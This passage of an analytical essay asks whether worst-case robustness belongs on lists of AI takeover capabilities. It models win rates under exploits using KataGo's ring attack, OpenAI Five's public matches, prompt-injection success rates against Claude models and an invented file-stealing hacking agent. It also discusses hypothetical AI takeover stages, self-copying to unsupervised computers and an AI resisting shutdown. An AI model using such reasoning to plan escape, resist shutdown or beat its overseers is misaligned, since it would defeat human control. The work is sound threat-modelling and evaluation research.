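The comparison also depends on how much damage an exploit does. If both systems still won more than about 68% of contests after the opponent found an exploit, the skilled system would be ahead. An $r$ of 0.03 is severe but not absurd. In August 2018 OpenAI let an audience choose the characters for OpenAI Five, its team of programs for the video game Dota 2, and they deliberately picked a bad line-up. OpenAI Five estimated its chance of winning at 2.9%, compared with 76.2% at the same stage of the previous game, and it lost.

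### Time, access and secrecy

An opponent has to find the exploit before the contest ends. Suppose the values of $f$ in the table describe a ten-day contest, and that an opponent who hasn't yet found an exploit has the same chance of finding one each day. The overall chances of winning then depend on the contest's length.

| Length of contest | Skilled system | Robust system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 96% | 90% |
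| 3 days | 89% | 89% |
| 10 days | 70% | 88% |
| 30 days | 36% | 85% |

With these numbers, the skilled system has the advantage in contests shorter than about three days. A system that wins before anyone probes it has an $f$ of zero, so its weaknesses make no difference. An AI that prepares in secret and then acts suddenly, as in Bostrom's scenario, could have this advantage. But the opponent starts searching for weaknesses once it has something to practise on, which may be long before the contest. A government that had spent a year attacking an earlier version of the AI might have an exploit ready on the first day.

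An opponent's access to a copy of a system can therefore matter more than the length of the contest. If keeping the skilled system's weights secret reduced its $f$ from 0.30 to 0.05, that system would win 94% of contests. The robust system would win at most 90%, even if nobody ever exploited it, because it loses 10% of ordinary contests.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warns against relying on secrecy, because people have carried out many successful attacks without access to the target. A Go player on the FAR.AI team adapted the ring attack to Leela Zero after only a few games of trial and error.

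Changing a system may protect it better than hiding it. Wang and colleagues found that an adversary trained against the latest version of KataGo also did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not against a still earlier one. Adversaries that beat the earliest version did badly against the later two. An opponent who practises on an outdated copy may therefore learn tricks that no longer work, although some weaknesses last through a long period of training.

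### Repeated contests and shared weaknesses

A struggle for power would probably involve many contests. The table shows what happens to the two systems over ten contests, assuming the results are independent.

| Over ten contests | Skilled system | Robust system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that no opponent finds an exploit | 3% | 82% |
| Expected number of wins | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Chance of winning all ten | 3% | 29% |
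| Chance of winning at least one | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

If a system loses only some money or time when it is defeated, the expected number of wins is a reasonable measure, and the robust system's lead is modest. If the opponents would shut a system down after one defeat, the robust system is about ten times as likely to survive. If a system needs only one success, such as copying itself onto an unsupervised computer, both systems are almost certain to succeed, and robustness matters very little until the opponents start looking for the copy.

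The 3% figure assumes that the chance of exploitation is the same in every contest. Suppose instead that the skilled system is equally likely to be one that nobody can exploit or one that each opponent has a 60% chance of exploiting. The average $f$ is still 0.30, but the chance of getting through ten contests without exploitation is about 50%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) makes the same mathematical point about language models that repeatedly attempt problems of different difficulty.

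Tests of prompt injection fit this pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark. A single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent and equally difficult, the estimated success rate would be 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The actual rates were 33.6% and 63%. The estimate is fairly close for ten attempts but greatly overstates the risk from 100.

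A system can reduce $f$ by having several independent defences, all of which an attack must get past. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) shows that each added defence multiplies the number of attacks needed to break through. In one example, each defence fails 43% of the time. Nine such defences keep the chance of a breach by a single attack below one in 1,000, and 25 are enough to give the same protection against a million attacks. This works only if the defences fail independently. If all 25 rely on the same language model, one trick might defeat them all.

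Running many copies of a system protects it much less if the copies share weaknesses. Suppose the skilled system runs ten copies against a single opponent that has a 30% chance of exploiting each one, and it wins if at least one copy survives. The chance that the opponent exploits all ten is about six in a million if their weaknesses are unrelated, but 30% if they all have the same weakness.

Opponents can also share the weaknesses they find. If ten opponents each search and immediately share their findings, the chance that at least one finds an exploit is 97% for the skilled system and 18% for the robust one. If every copy of a system has the same weaknesses, each copy's chance of winning its contest is then 6% for the skilled system and 74% for the robust one. But copies can share a repair just as quickly, so the result may depend on which side finds the weakness first.

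### OpenAI Five's public matches

OpenAI's Dota 2 programs were strong systems that faced thousands of opponents. The first played a one-against-one version of the game. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that the program beat Sumail, one of the best players of that version, by six games to none, and that he called it unbeatable. OpenAI then let players at an event try to beat it by any means possible.

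Over more than 1,000 games, the players found three kinds of exploit. In one, a player got the computer-controlled soldiers to chase him around the map until the program's defensive tower fell. Another used a particular pair of items to gain an early speed advantage, and the third required several difficult attacks in quick succession at the start. The program had done very well against some of the world's best players, but other players could beat it once they had time to experiment.

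Earlier that week, a professional had won a game against OpenAI's program by buying an unusual item early. OpenAI then added this choice to the program's training, so later opponents could not count on the same exploit.

OpenAI Five played the full game of five against five. It beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none in April 2019. OpenAI (2019) then opened it to the public to find out how far it "is exploitable or can otherwise be reliably beaten". *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the results of the four-day trial:

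- OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams.
- It won 7,215 games, or 99.4%.
- Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games between them.

OpenAI counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins because people often leave when they are losing. A small number probably left for technical or personal reasons. Excluding all the abandoned games lowers the win rate only to 99.0%.

In the model's terms, the overall chance $W$ was about 0.99. We can't tell from the results how many of the 42 losses came from exploits rather than ordinary good play. Even if all of them came from exploits, and $r$ was 0.03, the average $f$ was only about 1% per game. This is strong evidence of robustness against members of the public with a few days to experiment.

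OpenAI Five's 99.4% win rate is an average over teams with very different chances of beating it. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that one team won ten games. If every team had the same 0.6% chance of winning each game, ten wins for one team would be almost impossible, even in fifty games. That team was either much better than the others or had found a way to win that it could repeat. Its own record against OpenAI Five would therefore be far more useful for predicting their next match than the overall 99.4%.

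It is less clear whether the public as a whole got better at exploiting the program. During the trial, when the program had won 1,923 games and lost 9, VICE reported that players were learning to exploit its weaknesses. The program had lost 0.47% of its games by then and, going by the final total, lost 0.62% of the later ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that the Dota community had catalogued the program's weaknesses, but nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-written game programs.

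The public had no copy of OpenAI Five to train an adversary against, and the program played with only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, which gave opponents fewer ways to surprise it. OpenAI soon showed that a computer opponent could do much better. It trained a second program, Rerun, from scratch with about 20% of the computing power it had used for OpenAI Five. Rerun beat the final version of OpenAI Five in over 98% of games.

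Rerun was trained against itself and was a stronger player in general, so its victories over OpenAI Five are not evidence of a particular exploit. They do set an upper limit on the compute needed to train an opponent that could beat OpenAI Five. By Tseng and colleagues' measure of training-compute robustness, OpenAI Five's score was at most about a fifth of its own training compute. An opponent trained specifically to beat it might have needed much less.

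### When the opponent has weaknesses too

The simple model includes only the system's own weaknesses. But the system may also exploit its opponent. Let $f$ now be the chance that the opponent finds a usable exploit first, $g$ the chance that the system does, and $q$ the system's chance of winning if it does. Then

$$W = (1-f-g)p + fr + gq.$$

If $f$ stays the same, a small increase in $g$ raises the probability of winning by $q-p$ per unit. A system that already wins 99% of ordinary contests can gain almost nothing from this, while one that wins only 20% could gain a great deal. Searching for exploits is therefore especially useful to the weaker side, such as the Go adversary that lost to amateurs but beat KataGo.

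The strong side can still benefit from searching if finding an exploit first prevents the opponent from using one. Suppose the skilled system searches as fast as its opponent and wins 97% of the contests in which it finds an exploit first. Each side then has about a 26% chance of finding one first, and the skilled system's overall chance of winning rises from 70% to 74%. If it searches ten times as fast as its opponent, its chance rises to 89%, about the same as the robust system's chance without searching.

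Who wins depends on how the two sides' weaknesses compare and how fast each side can find the other's. A hackable AI facing a government with well-protected computers is in a worse position than the same AI facing a government whose officials it can easily deceive. But the officials' gullibility helps the AI only if it can deceive them before they hack it.

The contest may also end without a winner. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, from FAR.AI, considers a world in which AI systems never become robust and can repeatedly exploit one another. Fear of retaliation might deter them from serious attacks, or they might agree not to attack. The paper argues that deterrence would be unstable, partly because it is often hard to tell who carried out a cyberattack. It also considers a case in which one system gains a large enough lead to defend itself against all the others.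 Its greater capability could then make up for weaknesses that would be fatal in a more equal contest.

### Three rules for judging a system

Someone choosing between systems often doesn't know which kind of opponent the system will face. The table gives each system's overall chance of winning against three kinds of opponent. It includes a third invented system, which always has an even chance of winning. The figures for an opponent with a copy of the system to practise on use an assumed $f$ of 0.95 for the skilled system and 0.50 for the robust one.

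| Opponent | Skilled system | Robust system | Even-chance system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual, never finds an exploit | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| Determined, without a copy | 70% | 88% | 50% |
| Determined, with a copy | 8% | 47% | 50% |

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes three common rules for such choices, and each rule favours a different system here.

**Expected value** weights each result by its probability. If 90% of opponents are casual, 9% are determined but have no copy and 1% have a copy, the skilled system wins 95.5% of contests on average and the robust system wins 89.4%. With equal numbers of each kind of opponent, the robust system would have the higher average. This rule suits a business that uses a system in thousands of small contests, can estimate who its opponents are and can tolerate losing some contests.

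**Maximin** chooses the system whose worst result is best. The three systems' worst results are 8%, 47% and 50%, so it picks the even-chance system. That choice gives up a great deal against casual opponents to gain three percentage points against the most dangerous ones. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that the statistician Leonard Savage called this kind of rule "ultrapessimistic". It makes more sense when a single defeat is final and the opponent can study the system before deciding how to attack, because the opponent will then try to bring about the worst result.

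Under **minimax regret**, a developer works out how far each system falls short of the best available choice against each kind of opponent, then picks the system whose largest shortfall is smallest. The largest shortfall is 42 percentage points for the skilled system (against an opponent with a copy), 49 for the even-chance system (against a casual opponent), and 9 for the robust system, so the developer picks the robust system. The rule suits a developer who must decide how much skill to give up for robustness but has no credible probabilities for the different opponents.

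Minimax regret has a known flaw, which *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) traces to the debate over Savage's 1951 paper. Adding an option that nobody would choose can change which of the other options the rule ranks first. Suppose a developer adds a decoy system that wins 97% of contests against opponents who practise on a misleading copy, but only 20% against everyone else. This raises the robust system's largest shortfall to 50.5 points, so the rule switches to the even-chance system, even though the original three systems' chances of winning have not changed. Some decision theorists regard this as a serious objection, but others do not think it justifies rejecting the rule.

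These comparisons work only if the rows are kinds of opponent. If the rows were "the opponent finds an exploit" and "the opponent does not", the skilled system would win as often as the robust one in the first row and more often in the second. The skilled system would seem the obvious choice, because the table would not show that opponents find exploits in it fifteen times as often as in the robust one.

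The worst case also depends on whether someone wants the system to win. A company that wants its own system to win should worry about an opponent with an excellent exploit, so caution leads it to value robustness. For people worried that a hostile AI might win, the worst case is that nobody finds an exploit in time. Then $f$ is zero and the AI's chance of winning is $p$, so caution leads them to judge the AI by its skill. They can still use expected value to decide how much to spend on searching for weaknesses. If they could raise $f$ from 0.02 to 0.30 against an AI with a $p$ of 0.90, its chance of winning would fall by 24 percentage points.

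### Where the model fails

The model is least useful when nobody can estimate $f$. An estimate from KataGo's public games before the 2022 attacks would have put $f$ near zero, but $f$ was close to one for an opponent with a copy of KataGo and enough computing power.

Maximin and minimax regret do not need probabilities, but they still cannot account for possibilities the decision-maker has not thought of. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* points out that decision theory starts from a list of everything the decision-maker thinks could happen. Someone who had never imagined an adversary trained against a frozen copy would have left out the most important possibility.

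The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that people can always assign probabilities, and that all the rules for deciding without them are terrible. His view has some practical appeal for a single contest, where the formula uses only the average value of $f$ and a rough guess is enough for a prediction. But a guess doesn't make up for missing evidence, and two reasonable people might guess 0.02 and 0.60 for the same system. It may be more useful to work out the value at which the decision changes. Someone comparing the skilled and robust systems need only judge whether the skilled system's $f$ is above or below 0.11, though even that may be impossible without a serious attack.

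An $f$ measured in one setting may also not apply in another. VentureBeat reports that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. An $f$ from the coding tests would therefore have been badly misleading about the graphical interface.

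A single value of $p$ can mislead too, because a system may do well against some ordinary opponents and badly against others. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) examines three Go programs, Zen and two versions of AlphaGo (here called A and B). Zen beat A in 60% of games, A beat B in 70%, and B beat Zen every time. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

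Balduzzi and colleagues' remedy is to give each program two further numbers, $a$ and $b$, which represent its style. With a suitable scale for the ratings $R$, the chance $P$ that program $i$ beats program $j$ is then

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = R_i - R_j + a_i b_j - b_i a_j.$$

The last two terms can make $i$ the favourite against an opponent with a higher rating. This version predicted the right favourite in all three pairings. But it learns each program's style from past results, so it cannot predict an exploit that nobody has used yet.

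The values of $p$ and $f$ can also affect each other. A very successful system attracts more people who want to beat it, which may raise its $f$. Adversarial training can lower $f$ but also reduce $p$, as it did for the Go program that went through nine rounds of attack and defence.

Finally, $f$ can change during the struggle. Suppose the skilled system repairs its weaknesses quickly enough to halve its $f$ after each contest, while opponents of the robust system share what they learn and raise its $f$ by ten percentage points each time. The robust system leads by 18 points in the first contest, but the skilled system leads the second, 85% to 80%. Predicting the winner of a long struggle would require knowing how fast each side learns, which a test of a frozen system cannot measure.

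## Whether robustness should be its own entry

Nobody seems to have published a direct argument for or against adding worst-case robustness to capability lists. Most of the case on each side is therefore reconstructed from debates about related questions, such as whether capable AI systems will repair their own flaws.

### The case for a new entry

A new entry is worth adding only if people can't already infer its content from the others. In the LessWrong discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, one of the researchers who attacked KataGo describes an accidental test of this. When the project began, about half of those who gave an opinion thought the team was extremely unlikely to find the kind of vulnerability it later found. The other half thought such vulnerabilities obviously existed and that demonstrating one was pointless. Both groups were usually very confident,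 though the proportions are only the researcher's impression because the team didn't run a survey. KataGo's strength was public knowledge, but it did not settle whether KataGo had such a vulnerability.

Rabanser and colleagues take a similar view of everyday reliability. They divide it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, treat all four as independent of raw capability, and conclude that each needs its own evaluation.

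Robustness can also decide contests, as it did for KataGo and for the hypothetical skilled system that won 99% of its ordinary contests but only 70% overall. A list that leaves robustness out makes it easy to assume that a system will win because it plays better than anyone.

### The argument from chess

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, offer a prominent example of reasoning from strong play to victory. They suppose that someone has built an AI far more capable than humans, with a drive to preserve itself and goals that conflict with ours. They argue that trying to anticipate how it might escape control is futile. We can't predict the exact moves chess programs will use to beat us, "despite knowing with certainty that they will win". Similarly, we can't predict what the AI would do, so our countermeasures might fail against a strategy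 nobody foresaw.

Bengio and colleagues use the chess comparison to illustrate unpredictability. They conclude only that countermeasures could prove inadequate, and they recommend caution because a catastrophe is possible, though not certain. Exploitable weaknesses in AI systems do not refute that. But the comparison also suggests that the outcome would be as certain as it is in chess, and they do not separately consider whether the AI might have a weakness that its opponents could exploit. The skills they go on to discuss are deception, persuasion, programming, hacking, AI research and long-term planning.

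Someone could have made the same argument about Go in 2021, when nobody could predict KataGo's moves and almost everyone would have said it was certain to beat any human. An amateur beat it a year later. More than two years after that defeat, Bengio and colleagues gave "beating all humans at the game of Go" as an example of superhuman ability, which is still accurate as a description of ordinary play.

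Chess may also be an unusually favourable example. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* predicts that chess programs will be harder to exploit than Go programs, because in chess even a search guided by hand-written rules is enough for superhuman play. No one has written rules that produce superhuman performance in a struggle for power.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a stronger version of the inference during the 2016 match between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (2016), he argued that the only useful explanation of such a program's move is that it leads to a win, and that a human expert who thinks the program has made a mistake should conclude that the mistake is their own. Predicting a systematic error would mean claiming to know of "a publicly knowable instrumental inefficiency",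 which he compared to spotting an exploitable pattern in stock prices with the naked eye.

AlphaGo then lost the fourth game. Yudkowsky added a note saying that the loss partly invalidated the essay, and that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs". He used the term "Kasparov Window" for play that is partly superhuman but flawed enough for a human to understand and sometimes defeat, and thought the window might be wider than he had supposed. He still thought chess programs were well past it, and expected debugged Go programs within a few years.

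The ring attack is a publicly known inefficiency of this kind, in a program stronger than AlphaGo. Anyone who knows the attack can predict that a vulnerable version of KataGo will fail to defend a ring of stones that is in danger. Yudkowsky's advice is still good for most positions, since an amateur who thinks KataGo has blundered is nearly always wrong. It fails where somebody has tested a particular weakness and knows it can be exploited.

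Bostrom's version is more careful. According to a blog summary of his chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), he thinks we can infer some of what a superintelligence would bring about even if we don't know its methods, at least if it has no intellectual peers and humans have not arranged effective safety measures in advance. A stock of tested exploits might count as such a measure, so robustness could matter under his conditions, though they don't mention it.

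### Overlap with the existing entries

A defender of Bostrom's list could reply that it already covers robustness, because *Superintelligence 8* includes "overcoming opposition" in strategizing. A superpower must also substantially exceed the combined capabilities of everyone else. If outsiders could reliably wreck an AI's plans, the AI would not have a strategizing superpower.

This reading of the definition is hard to fault, but it makes the superpower much harder to recognise. KataGo's plans were excellent against every ordinary opponent, so excellent plans would no longer be enough to show that a system had the superpower. Evaluators would have to search for exploits before crediting a system with strategizing. A new entry would require the same work, so the only remaining disagreement is about where to record the result.

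Another objection is that robustness is the wrong kind of thing to list alongside hacking and persuasion, because it describes how well a system does those things when someone is trying to make it fail.

This objection is mostly right. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every hidden instruction in one restricted coding environment but often obeyed them when it used a graphical interface, so a single robustness score for the model would have described neither setting. Still, existing lists include more than skills, such as access and persistence in Sienicki and Sienicki. Some weaknesses also affect a whole system. A language model that obeys instructions hidden in text may do so whether it is hacking, trading shares or writing to officials. The objection therefore supports attaching robustness to the existing skills rather than ignoring it.

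Someone could also object that a list with robustness on it would soon have to include everything that helps anyone gain power. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, does not discuss what belongs on a capability list, but her examples could support this objection. She points out that elephants do not rule gnats and that Mensa is not a major force in the world, and she doubts that greater intelligence must win out over other advantages, such as money, social standing, allies and evident trustworthiness.

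A reasonable limit is to include only what the system takes with it when it moves. An AI that copies itself to a new computer may lose its allies and its bank account, but it keeps its hacking skill and the flaws in how it hacks.

### Whether robustness affects who gains power

People and institutions can be exploited too, so their weaknesses might offset those of AI systems. The FAR.AI researchers suggest that humans may also have adversarial examples, inputs that make them fail badly. These would be harder to find, because experiments on people are expensive and nobody can inspect a brain the way they can inspect a program.

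AI systems and human organisations need not be equally exploitable. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, an early paper on the KataGo attacks, concludes that normally superhuman systems "may still be less robust than humans". The adversary in that paper beat KataGo but lost easily to human amateurs. An attacker with a copy of a program can also try thousands of tricks on it and reset it after each one, whereas an official who has seen through two forged letters will be suspicious of the third. Weaknesses can be harder to fix in an organisation, however, because it can't update all its staff overnight as a developer can update software.

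The more exploitable side may therefore differ from one contest to the next, so identifying it requires measuring both the AI's weaknesses and the humans'. Hacking is on the list even though humans can hack too, and robustness can be listed on the same grounds.

Another objection is that Bostrom's list only needs to name skills that could each be enough to start a takeover, since an AI with one strong skill might use it to acquire the others. Robustness is not one of them. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses at random can't be exploited but gains no advantage over any opponent.

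That is true, but a skill is enough only if the AI stays in the contest long enough to use it. Bengio and colleagues sketch a takeover in three stages:

1. The AI makes careful plans and acquires resources and skills.
2. It gains influence through manipulation, bribery and hacking.
3. It disempowers humanity, for example with engineered bioweapons.

Suppose opponents have an independent 30% chance of finding a fatal exploit at each of the three stages. The AI then gets through all of them only 34% of the time, even if nothing else goes wrong. At 5% per stage, it gets through 86% of the time. The objection is strongest for an AI that acts so quickly or secretly that nobody has time to search. Otherwise, whether one superpower is enough depends partly on how robust the AI is.

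### Whether a capable system would repair itself

Some writers expect capable systems to fix their own weaknesses. The FAR.AI researchers raise the possibility that an AI could improve itself until it is no longer exploitable. Yudkowsky thought that "superhuman with bugs" would arise only where AI systems could improve themselves little or not at all. A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* pointed out that the researchers had attacked a copy of KataGo that never changed. Most old exploits would stop working against a rogue system that regularly trained larger versions of itself, and the system would keep changing while people developed new ones.

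The same commenter guessed that Go programs may be about a thousand times too small to avoid most such weaknesses. This was a rough estimate based on figures from image recognition. If it is right, making the programs larger might by itself remove many of the weaknesses.

Developers have largely fixed some flaws in Go programs. In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a member of the research team mentions two that used to be widespread. One involved the ladder, a zigzag chase across the board, and the other involved a complicated opening called the Flying Dagger. Developers targeted both, and neither is now a reliable way to beat the top programs.

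The ring weakness was harder to fix. KataGo's developers trained against it, but Wang and colleagues found that the core vulnerability survived. The commenter who expected rogue systems to outgrow old exploits also pointed out that after you patch the "circle exploit", somebody may find a "square exploit" or a "triangle exploit". A system can't deliberately repair a weakness it hasn't identified, and searching for weaknesses takes time and computing power. A system that survives the first attack could learn from attacks as they happen, but the FAR.AI researchers warn that this gives attackers influence over what it learns.

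Nobody has tested a system that redesigns itself freely while a capable opponent searches for its weaknesses, so the objection might be correct. If it is, such a system would score well on a test that allowed time for repairs, but expecting a high score is not a good reason to leave out the test.

### Whether anyone can define the worst case

Nobody can list everything an opponent might do in an open world, so nobody can identify the worst case. The FAR.AI researchers partly agree, since they expect exploitability to be much harder to limit in open-ended settings than in games.

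The objection rules out a guarantee of robustness, but evaluators can still report that a certain team, with a certain budget, tried to defeat a system and failed. Tests of skill are also incomplete, since nobody tests a hacking agent on every computer. Other industries manage without complete guarantees too. Bengio and colleagues cite aviation, where the standard is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, though they add that we are far from measuring the risks of AI so precisely.

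A more practical problem is that a weak search for attacks makes any system look robust. After the researchers patched KataGo's first weakness, they doubted their method could beat the stronger program and considered cancelling the training run. They let it continue because they had idle chips, and a few days later the adversary started to win. If they had needed the chips for something else, they might have reported that KataGo was robust.

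Human testers also have blind spots. One commenter estimated that 100 good Go players testing 1,000 ideas could have found the ring trick in ten weeks. Another doubted this because enthusiasts had played against Go programs for years without finding it. The second commenter argued that people tend to overlook the same flaws, while automated searches find different ones. This commenter cited a flaw in widely used AMD processors that could leak passwords and went unnoticed for three or four years, until someone tried a slightly new form of automated testing. A serious robustness test should therefore use both people and automated search.

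### Four ways of changing a list

An evaluator who accepts the case for including robustness still has to decide how to include it. A good method should add information, be measurable, and avoid counting the same weakness twice. Suppose she gives the invented skilled system a strategizing score of 70%, its chance of winning once exploits are taken into account. If she then subtracts the 29-percentage-point reduction due to exploits, she counts them twice and predicts a 41% chance of winning, which is far too low.

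| Change to the list | Added information | Double counting | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate entry | Some, but a single score hides differences between skills | Likely, because it overlaps with strategizing and oversight evasion | Difficult, because hacking and persuasion need different threat models |
| A robustness rating beside each entry | The most | Avoidable, if the skill score covers only ordinary opponents | Possible for a stated budget, but expensive |
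| A minimum level of robustness before any skill counts | Little, because the result is only a pass or a fail | None | Testers can show that a system fails, but not that it passes against every opponent |
| No change | None | None | Not needed |

The minimum condition is the worst choice for a list of dangers. In 2023 the FAR.AI researchers' best guess was that a moderately resourced attacker could exploit every machine learning system that did anything non-trivial. If so, applying the minimum condition strictly would have left every entry blank, even though an easily fooled system might still help someone build a weapon. The condition makes more sense in an argument that an AI would win a long conflict.

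If the list is meant to give early warning, it is reasonable to leave robustness out, because a poor robustness rating might tempt a developer to dismiss a dangerous skill. A separate entry would be hard to overlook, which may be enough for a short list in a philosophical argument. But it would not show whether the system's hacking or its persuasion lacked robustness.

A rating beside each entry is the best of the four options for predicting how a conflict would go. Reliability researchers already use something similar. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) sets out six dimensions for evaluating AI systems, including robustness and, for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory, recoverability. Its robustness questions cover changes such as rewording, tool failures and mild shifts in conditions, so a rating for use in contests would also need to account for an opponent.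 Recoverability would be useful too, because an exploit does less damage to a system that can recover from it.

A robustness rating matters more for hacking, persuasion and strategizing, which usually involve an opponent, than for AI development, which often does not. Even in AI development, though, an opponent could tamper with the data.

### A sample rating for hacking

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) is a useful model for such a rating. It reports what the adversary could see and do, how much computing power its training took and how often it won. The table gives the same information for an imaginary hacking agent, and all the details and results are invented.

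| Part of the rating | Example |
|---|---|
| Skill | The agent copies a marked file from 40 of 50 ordinary company networks, with 48 hours for each. |
| Threat model | The defenders can run a copy of the agent and watch what it does, but can't see its weights. They may put false files, fake services and hidden instructions on their network. They may not disconnect the network, or enter the agent's computer unless they trick the agent into letting them in. |
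| Adversary budget | Five security specialists have eight weeks, $200,000 worth of computing power and 10,000 practice runs. They must use automated search as well as their own ideas. |
| Failure criterion | The agent fails if it has not copied the genuine file after 48 hours, or if it gives the defenders access to its own computer. |
| Result under attack | The agent succeeds on 12 of 50 new networks, or 24%. |
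| Result after repairs | The agent succeeds on 21 of another 50 networks, or 42%, after its developer has had a week to repair it and the defenders have had another week to respond. |

The 80% skill score comes only from ordinary networks, so the rating does not count any loss to an exploit twice. With a sample of only 50 networks, the agent's true success rate against these defences is probably between 14% and 37%. A better team might reduce that rate further.

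The failure criterion depends on the genuine file because an agent's own report may be wrong. In the AgentSnare experiments, most of the intruders' claims of success were wrong.

Most real companies have no copy of the agent and no team of specialists with two months to study it, so 24% would be a poor prediction of the agent's success rate against them, and 80% is a better one. A national security agency might have far more than $200,000 to spend, and the agent's success rate against it could be even lower than 24%. Repeating the test with smaller and larger budgets would show how quickly the success rate falls as opponents put in more effort.

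At eight weeks each, such ratings would take one team 72 weeks for all nine capabilities on the list by Shevlane and colleagues, and the developer might have replaced the model by then. The team could save much of the effort by starting from attacks that worked on earlier models, as Tseng and colleagues did when they attacked the May 2024 version of KataGo.
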